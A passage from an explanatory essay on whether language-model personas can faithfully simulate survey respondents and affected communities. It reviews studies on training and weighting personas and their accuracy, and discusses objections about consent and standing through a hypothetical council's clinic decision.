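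But the extra information didn't make the personas less rational. In five games played for money, no prompted persona predicted people's choices better than the average choice did, and personas with richer information ranked people slightly worse. Both studies suggest that personal detail helps a persona match people's opinions more than their behaviour. A persona built from an interview with a fisherman may give his views on quotas accurately but predict poorly whether he would break one.

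### Training on the whole spread of answers

Training can use far more survey data than fits in a prompt. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models on SubPOP, a dataset that includes 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 American groups, such as Democrats or people in the South. The models learned to predict each group's full distribution of answers, whereas Ziaei's had learned from individual respondents' answers. The training minimised

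D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where p(x) is the share of the group that gave answer x and q(x) is the model's probability for it. As in ordinary text prediction, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real shares. For a group that splits 60/40, it is 0 for a prediction of 60/40, 0.02 for 70/30 and 1.18 for 99/1.

On Pew questions that the models hadn't trained on, the Wasserstein distance for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.138 to 0.094. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, it fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Sampling differences among real respondents would account for a distance of about 0.03. The distances printed in the paper give reductions of 32–42% across all four models, although its summary gives a maximum of 46%.

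The gains also carried over to new groups. Training Llama 2 7B closed about 47% of the gap between the original model and the sampling limit for groups in the training data, and about 43% for new ones. Suh and colleagues also checked that the trained model was using the group's name and hadn't just become better at predicting Americans in general. Its predictions for people with a given level of education were closer to that group's answers than to those of people with a very different level. The original model's predictions did not show this pattern.

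*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) builds on Ratto's finding that a survey's overall average can predict groups better than personas do. Imam trained a model on more than 12 million published distributions from about 40 countries. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how far a group departs from it. On 278 new questions, mostly from surveys in its training data, its average total variation distance (lower is better) was 0.045, compared with 0.056 for the national result alone and 0.051 for a simple statistical model that added each group's usual departure.

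However, Claude Opus 5.5 did better without this training, scoring 0.033 on a sample of new questions, compared with 0.047 for Imam's model. On surveys carried out after the underlying model's release, most of which repeated earlier questions, Imam's model was also less accurate than assuming that each group's last known gap from the national result hadn't changed. Imam sells a product based on the model, which makes these unfavourable comparisons more credible.

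Training a model on survey answers can increase or reduce the variety in its responses. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports an average variance of 0.06 for an untrained model, 0.09 for two trained ones and 0.10 for people, so training brought the spread close to that of people. It didn't help the models rank the questions by their average answer. In Ziaei's study, training reduced the spread, and raising the temperature to 1 only brought the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Mixing in answers from a model without this training raised the ratio to 0.62 in a separate test, but Nigeria's reached only 0.36. Anyone who trains a model on survey answers should check the spread for each group before using the model.

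Models like Suh's and Imam's also return only percentages, so they can help a researcher estimate how many people oppose a tax but can't represent those people in a discussion.

### Many personas for one group

When the personas do have to speak, using several for each group avoids treating one as the group's spokesperson. They don't all need long biographies. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions, using 20 personas described at four levels of detail. A single sentence giving an occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently increase variety, and reduced it on some models. Further details such as income and religion added almost nothing, while a 150-word life story helped a little.

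A higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives had very little effect on how much the opinions differed. But Yao measured only that difference, without human answers for comparison, so any extra variety may not match the disagreements real people have.

The mix of personas also has to match the population being studied. Suppose a researcher builds personas from interviews with 100 Catholics, of whom 60 attend Mass every week, but only 30% of the Catholic population being studied does. Each weekly attender's persona should get a weight of 30/60 = 0.5, and each of the others 70/40 = 1.75. If 80% of the weekly attenders' personas and 30% of the others agree with a Church teaching, the unweighted result is 60% agreement and the weighted result is 45%. Weighting doesn't correct personas that misrepresent the people in their own category.

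Faithfulness also requires knowing which groups each persona belongs to, which is harder when a model has written the personas. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with 34,907 life stories. A story may not give its narrator's age, for example, so the platform counts each story fractionally towards several groups. In two Pew surveys, its results were closer to people's answers than those of standard persona prompts.

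*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) pairs each real participant with one story. It scores every possible pair by the probability that the narrator has all the participant's traits. If a narrator is 70% likely to be a woman and 50% likely to be over 65, and the two are independent, the score for a woman over 65 is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. It then chooses a set of stories that reflects the whole sample. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) also selects personas so that the set as a whole resembles the population, which worked better than using the same pool without selection.

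Assigning a persona to the wrong group can cancel the benefit of extra detail. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a model write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys, and guess each person's demographics. These personas rarely did better than a bare label such as "You are male". On the General Social Survey, the total variation distance (lower is better) was 0.151 with the label, 0.163 with shopping histories and 0.169 with film reviews, which was no better than giving the model no information.

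Results improved substantially when the researchers assigned the personas by people's real demographics. Personas based on answers to other questions in the same survey worked best, especially for small groups.

Lee and colleagues used 30 personas per group and found that adding more helped little. But each persona estimated the whole distribution of answers, and the researchers averaged these estimates. If each persona had given a single answer instead, chance alone would have produced a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

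### Are larger and newer models more faithful?

Larger and newer models are generally better at predicting what a group will say. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test on economic questions, the error in predicted distributions fell with model size, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.142, compared with 0.185 for the best smaller model. On Imam's new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 5.

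There is much less evidence that models are getting better at playing people. Lutz and colleagues got their best results from OLMo 2 7B, one of the smallest models they tested. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random answers on the survey, because in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 99.9%. It was good at identifying the majority's answer but seems to have left out everyone who disagreed.

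Newer models haven't clearly helped digital twins either. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1. With Park and colleagues' interviews, GPT-4o matched 68.9% of answers in 2024 and Claude Opus 5.5 later matched 69.4%, although the scoring changed slightly between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 also flattened the answers of personas with only demographic details, whereas GPT-4o hardly did.

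Post-training could explain why prediction improves but role-play doesn't, since it made all of Grief-Albert and colleagues' models worse at playing respondents. Researchers can't easily test this on the strongest models because companies rarely release their base versions.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another, so it helps to know which kind a persona has:

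| Failure | What helps most | What may remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | Starting from a real survey result; asking for a prediction; training on survey distributions | The model gives figures but no reasons |
| Too little spread | Many personas based on real people's interviews or values, with calibration | The right amount of dissent may come from the wrong people |
| Wrong reasons | Interviews in people's own words; a one-page guide to a faith; training on an ethical constitution | Few studies have compared the reasons with adherents' own |
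| Stereotyped speech | An interview format; names, with care | Opinions may be no more accurate |

The evidence is weakest on whether personas give the same reasons as the people they represent. The studies of one-page religious guides and ethical constitutions didn't check whether adherents would give the same reasons as the models. Participants in Park and colleagues' study spent two hours describing their lives and views in their own words, but the main tests of their personas used multiple-choice questions and games. Researchers could ask the same participants to explain their answers and compare those explanations with the personas' explanations. This would show whether an interview also helps a model reproduce how someone thinks.

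## Can a persona stand in for an affected community?

Most of these remedies need survey answers or interviews from the people the persona represents, and for an affected community there may be neither. An affected community is a group defined by what a decision does to its members, such as the patients who will take a new drug, the households beside a planned road, or an indigenous people whose land a mine would cross. Its members may have little else in common, and perhaps nobody thought of them as a group until someone proposed the drug, road or mine.

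Suppose a council wants to replace a town's two doctors' surgeries with one clinic. It can build the clinic beside the bypass, where parking is easy, or convert an empty library in the centre. About 8,000 people would use the clinic. In a country of 60 million, a national survey of 1,500 people would include, on average, 0.2 of them. The survey might show how far people in general will travel to see a doctor, but not what these patients think of the bypass site.

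### Why there is seldom a standard to compare with

Researchers sometimes use people who imagine being affected in place of people who are. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared personas with members of a general online panel, who read hospital discharge summaries after being told to imagine they were patients. A persona that matched this panel would match the public's idea of being a patient, but someone who has just left hospital may be in pain or too tired to finish the page. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation, had paid online workers discuss a fictional city, and warns that they had no real stake in the outcome.

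Much of what the council needs to know is also local, recent or unwritten. An underpass may flood every winter. The bus company may have cut its evening service last week. Some older patients may avoid one surgery because of a rude receptionist but never have complained. The council can add such facts to a persona's prompt, but only after someone reports them. Some communities also deliberately keep knowledge private. An indigenous people may not want outsiders to know where a burial ground is, so a persona based on published text will either leave it out or make up a location.

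### Housing at the end of the road

Planning researchers have compared personas with real people on a question much like the clinic's. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a survey in which 843 American adults rated, from 1 to 4, their support for affordable housing 2 miles and an eighth of a mile from their home. Eight small open models answered the same questions while playing Democrats, Republicans and independents who rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright.

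For each respondent, the researchers calculated

D = support at ⅛ mile − support at 2 miles

and then subtracted the renters' average D from the owners', giving each party equal weight. If owners' support falls by 0.5 points as the project moves closer and renters' support falls by 0.2, the result is −0.3. Among the real respondents it was −0.285. The model Qwen 2.5 14B came close, at −0.242, and was the only one to pass the researchers' test of equivalence. Most of the others showed little difference between owners and renters, or the opposite one.

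The test was fairly lenient because its margin of 0.20 was about 70% of the human effect. Qwen also understated the difference between Republican owners and renters and overstated the difference between independent owners and renters. Within a typical group, its answers had about a tenth of the variance of people's answers. Changing which distance came first shifted its result by 0.367, more than the human effect. A council that relied on these personas might correctly expect more opposition from owners but misjudge which owners would object and how many would welcome the project.

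Larger models may do better, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that personas can represent the neighbours of a real project, because the 843 respondents were a sample of American adults reacting to an imaginary one.

### Interviewing a model

Interviews can bring out things that survey questions don't cover. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) examined whether personas could take part in interviews. They recruited 19 researchers who had interviewed people about subjects such as gig work, disability and life in care homes. Each researcher brought the transcript of a real interview, gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a similar participant, and questioned the persona for 30 to 45 minutes. Altogether, the researchers had 179 exchanges with 44 personas.

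Many researchers were surprised at first by how familiar the personas' answers were. One had studied care homes, and the persona complained, as real residents had, about having no say over daily routines. Differences appeared as the interviews went on. A persona of a worker managed by software mixed the workers' view with the management's, and listed benefits that managers believe in but workers often don't experience. The personas also rarely disputed the assumption behind a question, whereas real ride-hailing drivers had contradicted a researcher who assumed that the apps told them too little. When personas of occupational therapists were interviewed, they kept to best practice, which is not to separate people with dementia from other residents. Real therapists had also begun by describing best practice, but admitted on the fourth day that they often did separate residents with dementia.

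In the clinic case, a receptionist persona might explain how patients are supposed to book an appointment. After a few conversations, a real receptionist might admit that she keeps two slots free for people who can't use the phone system, which the council would need to know before it closed the clinic.

The researchers knew they were questioning a model, and most were sceptical beforehand. GPT-4 Turbo is also old, and nobody had given it interviews with the people it was imitating. Some of the failures would be easy to test more rigorously. For example, a researcher could put a false assumption into every fifth question and count how often residents and personas object to it.

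### What disabled people noticed

In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) asked disabled people to judge how a chatbot portrayed them. In 19 online focus groups, 56 participants gave the chatbot prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task" and discussed what it wrote. In one story, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him. In another, a man with no legs becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy new legs.

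When the prompt named no disability, the chatbot mentioned wheelchairs most often. It left out many of the disabilities the participants had, and when asked about invisible disabilities, it described a girl with no arms or legs. Its disabled characters were often lonely and passive until a stranger helped them, usually by picking them up or pushing them somewhere without asking. One participant who uses a wheelchair said people in grocery stores push him out of their way like this.

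The participants rarely called the stories offensive or toxic, the qualities developers usually test for. They suggested 33 other terms, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". A model could therefore pass a standard test for toxic language and still portray disabled people in ways they recognise as wrong.

This is indirect evidence about personas, because the chatbot told stories about disabled people and didn't speak as one. The chatbot was also much weaker than current models. A later study, *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), compared how models and disabled people explain ableism (prejudice against disabled people). The models recognised some of the prejudice, but their explanations contained wrong assumptions and sounded judgemental. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compares models' portrayals with Reddit posts in which disabled people describe themselves.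 The posts give researchers a standard written by members of the group, although only by those who post on Reddit.

A disabled persona generated by a model like the one in the focus groups would probably ask the council for a ramp, which building rules may already require. A real blind patient might worry more about a touchscreen at the check-in desk.

### Accuracy and standing

All of these problems concern accuracy, and a better model with better information could in principle solve them. But even a persona that gave exactly the answers the community would give would lack standing, because nobody in the community has authorised it to speak for them.

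The worry is older than language models. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asked whether academics have legitimate authority to express other people's needs and goals, and whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. Lawyers, union representatives and councillors also speak for others, but a client can dismiss a lawyer, and union members can vote out a representative who gives too much away. Residents have no such power over a persona that the council has set up.

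Suppose the clinic personas correctly predict that 70% of patients would accept the bypass site in return for a free bus. The council builds there, then cancels the bus a year later. If patients had negotiated this deal, they could hold the council to it. But the council only predicted that they would agree, so they have no deal to enforce.

Patients might also change their minds after hearing one another at a meeting. A perfect persona could predict that too, but it couldn't change their minds for them. A persona also can't give consent for indigenous peoples, however accurate it is. Under the 2007 United Nations declaration on their rights, states should seek their free, prior and informed consent through their own representative institutions before taking measures that may affect them.

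Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make a similar distinction. They reviewed 16 proposals for using models in place of people in research and AI development. Ten favoured substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. Eight presented more diverse data as a benefit, and some of these suggested simulating women, racial minorities or "vulnerable populations". Agnew and colleagues think better models might overcome practical obstacles such as invented facts, out-of-date attitudes and poor coverage of minority opinions. But they argue that substitution also conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding, and that no improvement in the model would resolve this conflict.

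They use "representation" to mean responding to people's interests and "inclusion" to mean sharing power with them, an idea they take from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on citizen participation. People who take part in a project can refuse to answer, leave, complain, or report it to a regulator or a newspaper. When a persona replaces them, they lose these powers and the developers gain control. This objection would remain even if the persona were trained on more data.

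Their argument about understanding is less convincing as an objection to every possible persona. They say that researchers interpret people's behaviour partly by imagining themselves in the same position, which they can't credibly do with a language model. But forecasters learn about the weather from computer models without imagining themselves in the models' position. If personas had repeatedly matched a community's answers to new questions, researchers could learn about the community from them in the same way. The remaining problem is accuracy, because affected communities seldom provide enough answers for such a test.

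Standing also matters more for some decisions than for others. Few patients would mind if the council used personas to choose the typeface on the clinic's signs, but more would mind if it used them to decide whether to close the surgery they have used for thirty years.

### Preparing a consultation

The most modest use of personas is to prepare for a meeting with real people. British health researchers often ask panels of patients and members of the public to help shape their studies. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*, by Steele and colleagues, describes Panelyze, a system that does some of the preparation. It extracts the study's aims and the questions for the panel from the same documents the human panel will get, then generates a 30-minute discussion between sceptical, inquisitive and supportive personas. It uses the discussion to write plain-English summaries, patient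 information sheets, and a warm-up quiz for the human panel on the points that proved difficult in the discussion.

The council could do the same with its plans for the clinic. Personas might ask what an "integrated care hub" is, when it would open and how much parking would cost. *Beyond the Townhall* accepts that a simulated audience can suggest likely questions, such as those about cost and timing. If officials answered these questions in the leaflet, patients could spend the meeting on the underpass and the buses.

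In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) object to Panelyze even though its creators present it as a first step before human involvement. They say that the groups missing from patient panels are "not merely data gaps to be simulated", and that involving them requires consent, trust, payment and influence. They add that even much better models would deprive researchers of what they learn by building relationships with patients. Three of the four authors work in patient involvement and so have a professional stake, but they acknowledge that involvement is often only a formality.

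Their objection is strongest when the simulation reduces real people's opportunities to take part. If the council holds one meeting instead of four because the personas have "already covered" the main concerns, the patients lose three chances to influence the plan. They lose nothing if the council holds the same number of meetings with the same budget and better leaflets.

### Finding objections that others have missed

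Personas might also identify problems that neither officials nor residents would raise. Suppose they list 30 objections to the bypass site, patients later raise 20, and 12 appear on both lists, so the personas anticipated 60% of the patients' objections. Officials can check the personas' other 18 in an afternoon, and the exercise was worthwhile if one of those checks shows that ambulances can't turn at the entrance. But the eight objections that the personas missed may include a serious one, such as the flooded underpass.

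So the council can safely use the list to add agenda items, but not to remove any. It should also compare the list with one that two experienced planners could write in an hour, since they might anticipate just as many of the patients' objections.

This use of personas can also raise concerns that public meetings miss. These meetings are often unrepresentative, and Cai and colleagues point out that their records cover only the residents who show up. A cleaner who works nights will probably be asleep during an afternoon meeting, but a persona of her might point out that a clinic open from nine to five is little use to her. The council could then visit the depot at the end of a night shift and ask the cleaners themselves. If it records the persona's comment as the cleaners' contribution instead, nobody reading the minutes will notice that they were absent.

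### The case for simulation as a research method

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, give the fullest defence of simulated participants. They list 53 papers that compare models with human data. They accept that models' answers are too uniform, less accurate for some groups and too often shaped to please the user. They also warn that a model may match people's answers for different reasons, and may fail in new situations. But they think researchers can work on all these problems, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false leads.

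Their best evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues' study of 70 survey experiments with representative American samples. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the experiments' average effects, compared with 0.84 for ordinary people's predictions. Simulating the amount of data in most experiments also costs only tens of dollars. The council could try ten versions of its leaflet on personas and test the best two on patients.

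Predicting how effects differ between demographic groups was much harder, but the council mainly needs to know how the move would affect specific groups, such as people without cars or those on the estate beside the bypass. An accurate prediction for the average adult could hide a serious problem for either group.

Anthis and colleagues also reply to Agnew and colleagues that arguments about the value of participation apply to replacing people entirely, which they haven't seen anyone propose in the research literature. That is a fair description of what most researchers intend. But Kapania and colleagues mention a start-up, Synthetic Users, that advertised user research "without the users". People can also lose influence without anyone planning to replace them. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a system in which simulated residents evaluate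 a plan and a simulated planner revises it, and concludes that such methods make planning more inclusive. The revised plan may well suit more people, but no real resident takes part in that exchange, so it doesn't share power with them.

### When nobody can be asked

Some affected people can't take part. Suppose a developer will build 400 homes near the bypass in five years. Nobody lives there yet, so a persona of a future resident takes nobody's place at the meeting, and the standing objection is much weaker. The persona might point out that young families will need a clinic within walking distance. But no future resident can correct its mistakes, and records from similar estates would probably be better evidence of how many children to expect. The council could appoint a person to argue for the future residents. That person could use personas to look for arguments, and the council could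 question the person about the arguments they chose.

Patients with advanced dementia are a different case, because they have relatives and carers who know them, and some have written down their wishes. A persona built from a patient's old letters might remind the family of something she cared about. But it would be a poor substitute for the family, who can see how she reacts to an unfamiliar building.

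Sometimes people could answer, but asking them might do harm. Some researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study thought personas might spare victims of discrimination from reliving painful experiences, and one preferred simulating members of hate groups to meeting them. Others worried that personas would erase the victims' real experiences. Another researcher suggested working with members of the community to learn how to have such conversations. For the clinic, a support group for survivors of domestic violence could tell the council why a shared waiting room is dangerous, without any member having to describe what happened to her.

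### A persona that the community controls

Agnew and colleagues do not rule out personas that participants help to govern. They suggest having participants help set the agenda, letting them monitor whether the persona represents their concerns, and giving them ways to complain and seek redress. In the clinic case, a patients' association could build a persona from interviews with its members and use it to answer planners' routine questions between meetings. The association would read the answers, correct mistakes, and switch the persona off if the council misused it.

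Communication aids for people who have difficulty speaking, some of which now use language models, are a partial precedent. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which users found that these models could both help and hinder them. A user who chooses such an aid and can reject its suggestions still decides what to say. A community can't do this so easily, because its members disagree. A patient who prefers the library site needs a way to challenge a persona that favours the bypass, even when the association's committee is happy with the persona. The council still has to ask the patients themselves if it wants their agreement to either site.
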